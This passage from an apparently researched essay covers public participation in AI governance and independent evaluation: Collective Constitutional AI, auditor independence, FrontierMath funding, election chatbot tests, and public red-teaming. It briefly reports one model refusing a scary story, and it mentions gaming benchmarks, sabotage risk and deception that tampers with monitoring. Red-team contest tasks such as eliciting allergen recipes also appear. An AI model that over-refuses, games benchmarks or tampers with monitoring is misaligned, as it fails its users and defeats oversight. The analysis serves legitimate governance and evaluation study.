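Another of their examples, the US health insurance website HealthCare.gov, is weaker. Its menus and unexplained insurance terms confused many users when it opened in 2013. Studies with a varied group of applicants could have revealed this, as Mihalcea and colleagues say, but so could ordinary usability testing, which companies already do without sharing any power. The argument from knowledge supports asking people and taking good answers seriously, but it gives no reason to involve patients if a nurse or a complaints file could supply the same facts. It also depends on whether affected people find different faults than other testers do, which researchers have tested by, for example, asking members of stereotyped groups to red-team models.

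The fairness argument does not depend on such findings. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," Austin writes. This objection would hold even if Altman could predict every harm. Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll suggests that the public weighs the risks differently from the companies. It is not evidence that most people want a seat on a panel, or that those most exposed to harm agree with everyone else.

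The argument from fairness is hard to apply because almost everyone is affected somehow. The chatbot's supplier may lay off staff if the hospital rejects it, and taxpayers may have to pay if the hospital buys it. A plausible rule would give the most weight to people who face serious harm and cannot avoid it. That would put patients first, but it would not settle how much power they should have. Some decisions may also be too big for a panel. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets is a question for "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". Even a legislature would leave out the people most at risk from the bombing, because they live in another country.

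Official and campaigning bodies recommend involving outsiders both to learn from them and to share power with them, while companies mostly do it to learn. Kallina and colleagues reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to understand the setting in which people will use the system, and 26 to rebalance decision-making power. Of the 130 practitioners they surveyed, 58 per cent said they involved outsiders to understand their needs, but only 11 per cent to give affected people a say.

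### Workshops and panels drawn by lot

A co-design workshop brings affected people and developers together while there is still time to change the system. For the chatbot, organisers might invite 15 patients, relatives and nurses. At the first session, participants would describe what goes wrong with medicines now without assuming that software is the answer, as Mihalcea and colleagues recommend. At the second, they would sketch warnings, leaflets and test questions with the developers. The developers would then build a prototype, watch participants try it on made-up cases, revise it, and explain which suggestions they dropped and why.

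The argument from knowledge supports such workshops better than the argument from fairness does. Organisers can pick people with the right experience, but the fifteen people the hospital picked have no authority to speak for its other patients, and the developers still decide what to build.

Citizens' panels try to solve the first of these problems by choosing members by lottery, a method known as sortition. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) gives the example of Ireland, where a Citizens' Assembly recommended lifting the constitutional ban on abortion and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A panel usually works in five steps:

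1. Organisers send out invitations, and the people who accept form a pool of volunteers.
2. Software draws the panel from the pool. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), the panel should have the right size and resemble the population, and volunteers should have roughly equal chances of selection. These aims can conflict. If few young men volunteer, each of them needs a higher chance than other volunteers.
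3. Members hear from experts and interested groups and question them.
4. Members debate what they have heard. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers plan the seating so that each table has a mix of backgrounds and opinions.
5. Members vote on recommendations. Organisers often pass on only those with more than 75 per cent support, and the authorities don't always have to follow them.

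In Ireland the whole electorate made the final decision, which gave the result an authority that a panel alone would have lacked. A panel advising an AI company would have to rely on the company's promise to listen, because no public vote would follow.

A lottery can also miss the people with most at stake. If one adult in 200 has failing kidneys, a panel of 50 drawn purely at random has a 78 per cent chance of including none of them. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies whether permanent assemblies that replace their members every six or twelve months can give seats over time to groups too small to qualify for every panel. With 50 seats and a new panel each year, kidney patients would be due one seat every four years. That is little help if the hospital buys its chatbot in a year when they have none. The hospital could instead draw lots among its own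 kidney patients, which would better fit the view that affected people should have a say.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A third method turns public input directly into rules for a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, tried it in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the result in *Collective Constitutional AI*. To their knowledge, it was the first language model that developers had fine-tuned on principles from the public.

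The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. Developers then use these judgements to train the model to give the preferred kind of answer. Anthropic's own staff had written the constitution for its Claude models, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

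A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not track race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because such participants had given poor data in a pilot. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screen may have removed a large part of the public. People who have never heard of chatbots can still be affected by them, for example as patients who receive a dose that a chatbot recommended.

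Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything outside the scope of the exercise, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the researchers could not give the model that ability by changing its constitution.

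**Choosing statements.** Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

This penalises statements that one group dislikes. If 86 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If 95 per cent of the larger group but only 70 per cent of the smaller one agree, overall support is still about 86 per cent, but the score drops to 0.67. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would be included. The researchers reached that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

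**Writing principles.** The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, which none of the 21 starting statements had mentioned. That supports the argument from knowledge, although the participants were a cross-section of the public, not disabled people in particular. Anthropic's constitution included a principle against giving the impression of medical authority. One of the starting statements proposed a similar rule, but the public list did not include one.

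The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
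| Social bias test | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |

The two ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. The gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The 22-point gap in harmlessness was barely significant, and corresponds to raters preferring the standard model about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the models equivalent. They label this measure "harmfulness" in their results table, which would reverse its meaning, but they discuss it as harmlessness, so the public model was probably slightly worse on it.

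The drop in bias is the clearest benefit, but it comes from the text of the constitution, not necessarily from how the researchers obtained it. An Anthropic employee could have written the same principle about disability. The experiment also did not measure whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how well models follow individual principles.

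Some principles had effects that voters may not have expected. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one, but the public model, whose constitution included "Choose the response that is least scary", refused. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing examples of how a model might apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing such examples in future.

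### Later exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI addressed that weakness two years later in *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged specific answers instead of general principles. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

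The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, because participants did not review the rules themselves. OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers then accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less willing to change its higher-ranking rules, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

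Anthropic has continued to write its own constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers for their feedback, but commenting on a draft does not give reviewers a vote on it. In March 2026 the company also published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. The study had about 80 times as many participants as the 2023 experiment, but it left out people who are affected by AI and don't use Claude, such as patients whose nurses consult a chatbot.

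*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without "meaningfully" adopting them. That may be a little unfair to OpenAI, which promised changes to its rules and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such exercises. But in both companies, staff decide what to do with the public's answers.

Others have proposed more permanent arrangements. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with publicly owned models repeatedly draft, test and revise those models' rules with public input. A government has a clearer mandate than a company to set such rules, but this plan would not cover the commercial models that most people use.

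### Who takes part in practice

Kallina and colleagues' survey suggests that companies rarely choose participants according to who bears the harm. Far more respondents had involved typical users (58 per cent) or domain experts (23 per cent) than affected non-users (11 per cent), although 42 respondents (32 per cent) said their system affected such people. Of those 42, only 6 (14 per cent) had involved any affected non-users, compared with 9 per cent of the other 88. The difference was not statistically significant, although a survey of this size could easily miss a modest one.

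Each respondent answered about one real system, which makes the results more reliable than general statements about good practice. But the sample was 82 per cent male and 84 per cent European, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from the paid panel Prolific. Many of the systems were for internal use at a company, where outsiders may matter less. The advertisement also mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject, and the true figures could be even lower. None of the ten practitioners interviewed had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people, and nearly all said that management had set it.

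Mushkani's catalogue of 131 participatory projects shows what is possible when a project sets out to share power. The catalogue classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance. Only 6 are public consultations and 3 are co-governance. There are few consultations partly because the catalogue includes only projects with documented influence.

Even in these projects, outsiders seldom had power over the model. They helped to define the problem in 85 projects, but helped to collect data in only 37, took part in design in 24 and took part in training the model in 16. One reason may be that few community groups can afford to train a model. Four countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the projects, probably in part because the catalogue is skewed towards projects with English or German websites. A project's website may also make it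 look more democratic than participants find it.

### Unrepresentative samples, outvoted minorities and technical questions

Who gets left out of these exercises is a more serious problem than how few people take part, although critics often complain about the numbers. A random sample of a thousand people can be enough to measure national opinion, since it is usually accurate to within about three percentage points. But OpenAI required participants to read English, and Anthropic's partners screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time in communities that know little about AI. That would let more people take part, but attempts to teach participants in their own pilot had not solved the problem. Teaching also changes the people it is meant to include, so patients who have attended six weekends of lectures on drug safety no longer think quite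 like other patients.

Some researchers hope to use AI to process the views of far more people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports the idea but cites evidence that language models' summaries under-represent minority opinions and change with the order of the contributions. Replacing people with AI agents that argue on their behalf could also distort their views. According to earlier research cited in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents assigned political positions drift towards the underlying model's views as they debate. OpenAI found that automation could also miss subtleties. A researcher who read the responses realised that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not identify this preference.

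A second objection is that majorities can overrule minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a more democratic approach to training, but also as a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this by letting a large group with distinct opinions keep out a statement it dislikes, but it doesn't protect a small group whose members are spread across the opinion groups. If disabled people made up 2 per cent of each opinion group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, and pass easily.

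*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the method offers no formal guarantees, and compares choosing a constitution to electing a committee. Some committee voting rules give every large enough group a proportional share of the seats. Under such a rule, a fifth of the voters could choose about 15 of 75 principles, but those might contradict the other 60. In the 2023 vote, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The scoring formula excluded both for lack of consensus. A proportional rule might have included both and left the model to decide between them, which Huang and colleagues admit was already a weakness of their method. Neither rule makes the voters settle the conflict, as a panel with time to debate might. Legal rights that no vote can remove would probably protect a very small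 group better than any voting rule.

Finally, some questions may be too technical for a short session. Patients can't check whether a dose is right for someone with failing kidneys, and the missing rule on medical authority suggests that a public vote can overlook a sensible precaution. But patients can decide how much risk to accept if experts explain the options clearly. Suppose that, for every 1,000 prescriptions, one setting of the chatbot misses two dangerous doses and raises 100 false alarms, while another misses five and raises 20. A panel of patients could understand that choice in an afternoon, and they have at least as much right to make it as the supplier's engineers.

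The panel would still depend on whoever produced the figures. If the test had left out kidney patients, both settings might miss many more dangerous doses than the panel believed, and its members might not know to ask about the omission. They would need time to question the people who designed the test, and preferably their own adviser who works for neither the supplier nor the hospital. They would also need to meet again when an update changed the figures, so the panel could not dissolve after one weekend.

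## The case for evaluators independent of the companies

Patients choosing between two settings of a dosing chatbot need error figures they can trust, but the supplier has a reason to make its product look good. Supporters of independent evaluation therefore want outsiders to test AI systems without becoming the developer's partners. But an outside tester may still need the company's money, its permission to publish or its help with access to the system. Any of these can influence what the tester reports, even if nobody asks for a favourable result.

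There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in AI, so supporters draw an analogy with financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. AI evaluators may likewise depend on one large client, own shares in a company they test or hope to work there later. Evaluators who take no money can also face pressure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers cooperate voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants access to the next model may soften its criticism of the current one.

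### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, which it kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored 25.2 per cent on the benchmark, against 2 per cent for the previous best. The benchmark's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until a new version came out after the o3 announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

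A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the secrecy. By 21 January 2025, *Fortune* magazine had covered the dispute in Meyer's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025).

Epoch AI gave two accounts of what its contract allowed. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and wrote that the contract had barred the group from disclosing the funder, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around o3's launch. Some mathematicians had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI later wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it could have told all the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and needed permission only to name OpenAI publicly. It said it requested that permission before the November announcement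 and received it shortly before o3's. If the later account is right, the contract explains why OpenAI's name stayed secret, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling every contributor that an AI company was paying.

According to the same statement, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the 300 problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

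None of this shows that o3's score was false. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought it was genuine, but said the group could not vouch for it before running its own test. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, though only verbally. Commenters on the post noted that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It can run dozens of experimental models on the problems and keep the designs that score best, which rivals without access to the problems can't do.

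The 50 withheld solutions give Epoch AI an imprecise way to check for cheating. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems without cheating would solve between 7 and 18 of the 50 (14 to 36 per cent) about 95 per cent of the time. The check would expose a model that had memorised the other solutions and could do little else, but it would probably miss an advantage of five percentage points from cheating.

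In Epoch AI's defence, it approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI, and the benchmark might not exist without a sponsor. Earlier disclosure would have been a much smaller sacrifice than refusing the money. It would have let mathematicians who objected decline to take part, and let readers take OpenAI's access into account when they saw o3's score. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly.

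### What NIST's partners may say

Contracts can also restrict testers who receive no money. Organisations that join NIST's AI Consortium, which prepares tests and draft standards, must sign an agreement. The 2026 version limits their public statements about the consortium to a fixed text, which says that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new science of measurement for AI and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the consortium. NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" against members who go further. Members may repost announcements about NIST's AI work on social media only if NIST published them first.

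NIST has a sensible reason to control some of what members say publicly, since a software company might otherwise present its membership as government approval. But a ban on claiming endorsement would prevent that without preventing criticism. Suppose a patients' association joins the group that drafts testing standards, finds that the draft ignores people with failing kidneys, and proposes a change that is rejected. Under the fixed text, it could not tell the public that its proposal had failed, or why.

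That restricts speech about the consortium, not criticism of AI in general. The fixed text would not stop the association from testing a dosing chatbot on its own and publishing the errors. NIST's rule for opinion articles is less clear. Members who plan to publish "an external piece, such as an Op-Ed" must send the draft to NIST staff to review and clear. NIST does not specify whether the rule covers only articles about the consortium. It appears among questions about publicity for the consortium, which suggests that it does, but a cautious member might submit everything it writes about AI or write less.

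Agreements between companies and evaluators are usually hard to examine because the parties negotiate them privately. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use private information. Some companies don't name the evaluators they used. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release.

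### An election test from outside

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven chatbots and AI search tools. By late October, the firm had collected 151,872 answers to prompts that used the exact wording of common Google searches. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

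Anthropic objected that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The non-profit replied that it had checked the developer interface against the web version and found the answers comparable.

The objection is plausible. Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its replies to requests for voting advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. A developer who connects to the model directly may not get those instructions. But Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been off, not that they would have corrected the wrong deadlines.

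The non-profit's reply is hard to judge without knowing how many questions it asked. If it asked 100 each way, and Claude got 33 wrong through the developer interface and 25 wrong on the website, chance could easily explain the gap. A tester might then fairly call the results comparable even if the website's safeguards had prevented a quarter of the errors. To rule out an effect that large, the tester would need a much larger sample, with the same questions asked both ways on the same day. Anthropic could run such a comparison more easily than any outsider, since it knows which safeguards apply where.

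When testers found in 2024 that Meta's Llama 2 had invented a service for voting by text message, Meta replied that the model was for developers and that the public would not use it for election questions. But the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) points out that websites such as Poe already offered it to the public. A result from a developer interface may be weak evidence of how the company's own chatbot behaves, but it can still matter to people who use other products built on the model.

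Companies can also defend themselves with figures that only they have. In a test by NPR, five chatbots first refused to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three more prompts. Anthropic said that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. The figure may well be accurate, but NPR had no way to check it.

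A tester can be independent of AI companies without being neutral in every respect. The non-profit's questions about political attacks covered attacks on Democratic candidates, so readers can't tell from the results whether chatbots treat both parties alike. The tester's neutrality matters less for the voting questions, because anyone can check a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline.

### A risk review from inside

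METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had some of the access that the election testers lacked. Anthropic asked it to comment on a pilot report about sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Brundage and colleagues report that METR reviewed the company's methods, test results, descriptions of safeguards and information about the models' deployment.

METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. In its analysis of another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, METR used OpenAI's private statements about its plans when estimating what later models might be able to do.

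METR's access to the redacted passages added to the review, because outsiders could not have judged the redactions from the published version alone. But readers still cannot see those passages and have to trust METR's judgement, and METR relied heavily on what the companies told it. Readers also cannot tell whether METR's conclusions were softer because it hoped to see the next model.

### Rules for auditors

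Brundage and colleagues want to replace such voluntary arrangements with regular audits of frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company, because an audit of one chatbot could miss a riskier model that only staff use. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

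| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a few private documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the system's inner workings; safety records; interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
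| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

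Several rules would protect the auditors' independence:

- Disclosure. Auditors would publish their financial ties to AI companies. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company under audit, and other team members would have to declare theirs.
- Standard terms. Contracts would guarantee a minimum of access, independence and reporting, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own methods. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors would keep a record of its objections.
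- Cooling-off periods. People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before working on that company's audits. The proposal does not fix the length of the wait. It would let recent employees do narrow technical work for an audit led by someone else.
- Limits on dependence. An auditor would avoid earning a large share of its income from one client. In other industries the warning level is often 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees.

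The last rule would be hard to follow in such a small market. To keep every client below 10 per cent, an auditor would need at least 11 clients, and there may not be 11 frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or using auditors that also work for other kinds of client.

The proposal also calls for a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, like the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. That would guard against auditors who declare every conflict of interest but do careless work, which disclosure can't prevent. Some of the proposal's co-authors have a conflict of interest themselves, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, and mandatory audits would probably bring those organisations business.

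### Legal protection for testers

A company can still penalise researchers who have no contract with it. For example, a researcher might open several accounts under invented identities to find out whether a dosing chatbot treats patients with foreign names differently. If this breaks the terms of service, the company could close the accounts or threaten to sue. At the October 2024 workshop where Rumman Chowdhury criticised companies for grading themselves, speakers called for more legal protection. One of them, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, said that laws protecting security research should also cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

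The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. The version that Brundage and colleagues propose would protect researchers from lawsuits and account closures if they followed published rules for testing, reported faults responsibly and did not steal or misuse sensitive data. Companies could promise most of this on their websites without waiting for legislation. Auditors need similar protection, because a company could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. The proposal warns against blanket immunity, because if the law shielded both auditor and developer, a patient harmed by the software might have nobody to sue.

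A safe harbour protects outsiders from being penalised for testing, but it does not require companies to give them access or information. It would have protected the election testers from having their accounts closed, though Anthropic would not have had to tell them which safeguards were active.

### A common fund

Rules can easily ban linking an auditor's fee to the result, but the auditor may still hope for another contract from the company. Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $10 million would pay for between 16 and 33 audits at level 1, or up to ten at level 2.

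An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate assessors after a set period so that none became too close to one company. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. After each rotation, though, the new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The fund would depend on voluntary contributions from companies. If two large contributors withdrew after a harsh report, its managers might choose more lenient assessors next time. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI companies, provide the initial funding, which would also give the industry some influence over the rules. A compulsory levy would be safer. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, such as insurers, who lose money if an auditor understates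 a risk. They do not recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### How developers describe outside testing

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers describe a more limited role for outsiders. Outsiders can check whether a company's own tests support its conclusions, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. Developers engage them at the "times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. The Forum wants assessors to exercise independent judgement, but it sets no rules on pay, shares or job changes. It also says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary".

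Limiting auditors to the access they need is ordinary security practice, since every extra person with access to a model's inner workings could leak them. It becomes a problem when the company alone decides what is necessary, because auditors can't ask to see a riskier internal model if they don't know it exists. Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent mediator settle disputes over access, and that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

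The two documents conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different jobs. The Forum is right that a company may lack expertise in a field such as virology, and hiring a virologist to help design its tests is useful. But the company should not present that virologist's work as an independent check.

### What distance costs

The weakness of this view is that testers become less independent of a company as they gain the access they need to learn about its systems. The election testers could choose their questions and publish what they liked, but they could not see Claude's safeguards. METR could read passages that the public could not, but only because Anthropic agreed to share them. An auditor at level 3 would spend years among a company's staff, rely on them to explain the company's systems, and promise to keep much of what it learned secret.

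Some tests work better when the testers have no special relationship with the company. Criminals can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether a company would notice, testers must look like ordinary customers, and the result means little if the company knows who they are. Privileged access would spoil such a test, so testers need a safe harbour instead.

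Technology may reduce the conflict in other cases. In a secure test environment, auditors can run questions on a model without copying it or revealing the questions to the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Evaluators would also be more independent if companies could not punish them by withdrawing access. AI safety institutes mostly test by agreement with developers, so they can lose access just as private evaluators can. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary. Public buyers could go further by requiring audits. If a health ministry refused to buy any chatbot built on an unaudited model, a developer that shut out a critical auditor would lose hospital customers.

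There may not be enough independent auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time for specialised organisations that test frontier AI for safety. Many experts own shares in the companies, and strict cooling-off rules would exclude some of the people who know the systems best. Accountants and academics could fill some of the gaps, but they would need training.

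Until there are more auditors, outside evaluators with different ties can check one another. A patients' association could test the hospital's chatbot through its ordinary user interface, while an auditor with private access examined the supplier's records. If the auditor reported that the safeguards worked but the association kept finding that the chatbot recommended dangerous doses for kidney patients, the supplier would have to explain the difference. The association would need to know which version the auditor had examined, because otherwise the supplier could reply that the two had tested different versions.

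## Do different testers find different faults?

Most arguments for wider participation in AI testing assume that different people will find different faults. If a hospital's second tester finds only the same faults as the first, the hospital gains little beyond confirmation that those faults are real. A nurse would presumably notice problems that a software engineer misses, but few researchers have measured the difference.

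A good experiment would give several groups the same version of a system, the same instructions and the same number of hours. Judges would then sort the faults by kind and severity, without knowing which group had reported them. Severity matters because one tenfold overdose does more damage than ten misspelt drug names.

The experiment would also need at least two teams of each kind. Suppose a dosing chatbot has 100 faults, all equally easy to find, and any team finds 30 of them in a day. Two teams of pharmacists would both find about nine of the same faults, so the second team would add about 21 new ones despite having the same expertise as the first. If a team of nurses also added about 21, the hospital would have gained from the extra day of testing, not from the nurses' experience. Their experience would matter if they added clearly more faults than a second team of pharmacists, or more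 serious ones.

Published exercises rarely allow a comparison between different kinds of testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by the testers' expertise and lists most under only one category, such as domain experts or crowdworkers. One exception, an exercise by Gehrmann and colleagues, included both domain experts and expert red teamers. Kallina and colleagues found that companies rarely involve people who are affected by their systems but don't use them, which further limits opportunities to compare.

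Different testers can run the same benchmark questions, but published results rarely allow a comparison between them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Testers also use different settings, so these gaps do not necessarily reflect different perspectives. At least one detail needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5 per cent of the entries.

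### Public red teaming exercises

Large public exercises have taken place since 2023, when one was held at the hacker conference DEF CON. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three more from late 2024, all run by Rumman Chowdhury's organisation Humane Intelligence with government partners.

Any adult living in the United States could join the online exercise for NIST's ARIA pilot, a trial of methods for assessing AI's risks and impacts, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited people from fields such as AI research, cybersecurity, law, ethics and policy, so the group may have been less varied than open enrolment suggests.

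Participants in a capture-the-flag contest attacked three language models, trying to make the models break their rules as often as possible. According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, testers tried to get a meal planner to suggest recipes containing an allergen the user had declared. They also tried to make a travel assistant give information about fictional landmarks and to make a television guide reveal how a season ended.

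If every violation earns the same score, a contest like this encourages testers to repeat the same trick. Someone who uses one trick to get 20 peanut recipes would beat someone who finds a single new and dangerous fault. A prize for the first report of each kind of fault would give testers more reason to look for new ones.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that the wider pilot covered seven applications from five organisations and included ordinary model tests and field tests as well as red teaming. NIST (2025) combined expert annotators' judgements of the conversations with the testers' impressions. That could show where experts and testers see the same conversation differently. To learn whether lawyers and engineers find different faults, NIST would also have to sort the results by the testers' backgrounds.

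The second exercise was held that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA contest and divided them into two teams. Four model owners had submitted office software, including tools that generate video or answer questions about documents. The teams tried to produce bad outputs in six risk categories and then assessed how useful the categories had been. Selecting from the top scorers favoured people who were good at the kind of attack the contest rewarded, although Kennedy and colleagues say the teams still came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines.

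For the third exercise, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Testers looked for bias across nine countries and languages, online and in person. Participants' backgrounds were more likely to matter here than in the other two exercises, because a tester who doesn't know a culture may not recognise an insult in it. The results supplied data for new benchmarks.

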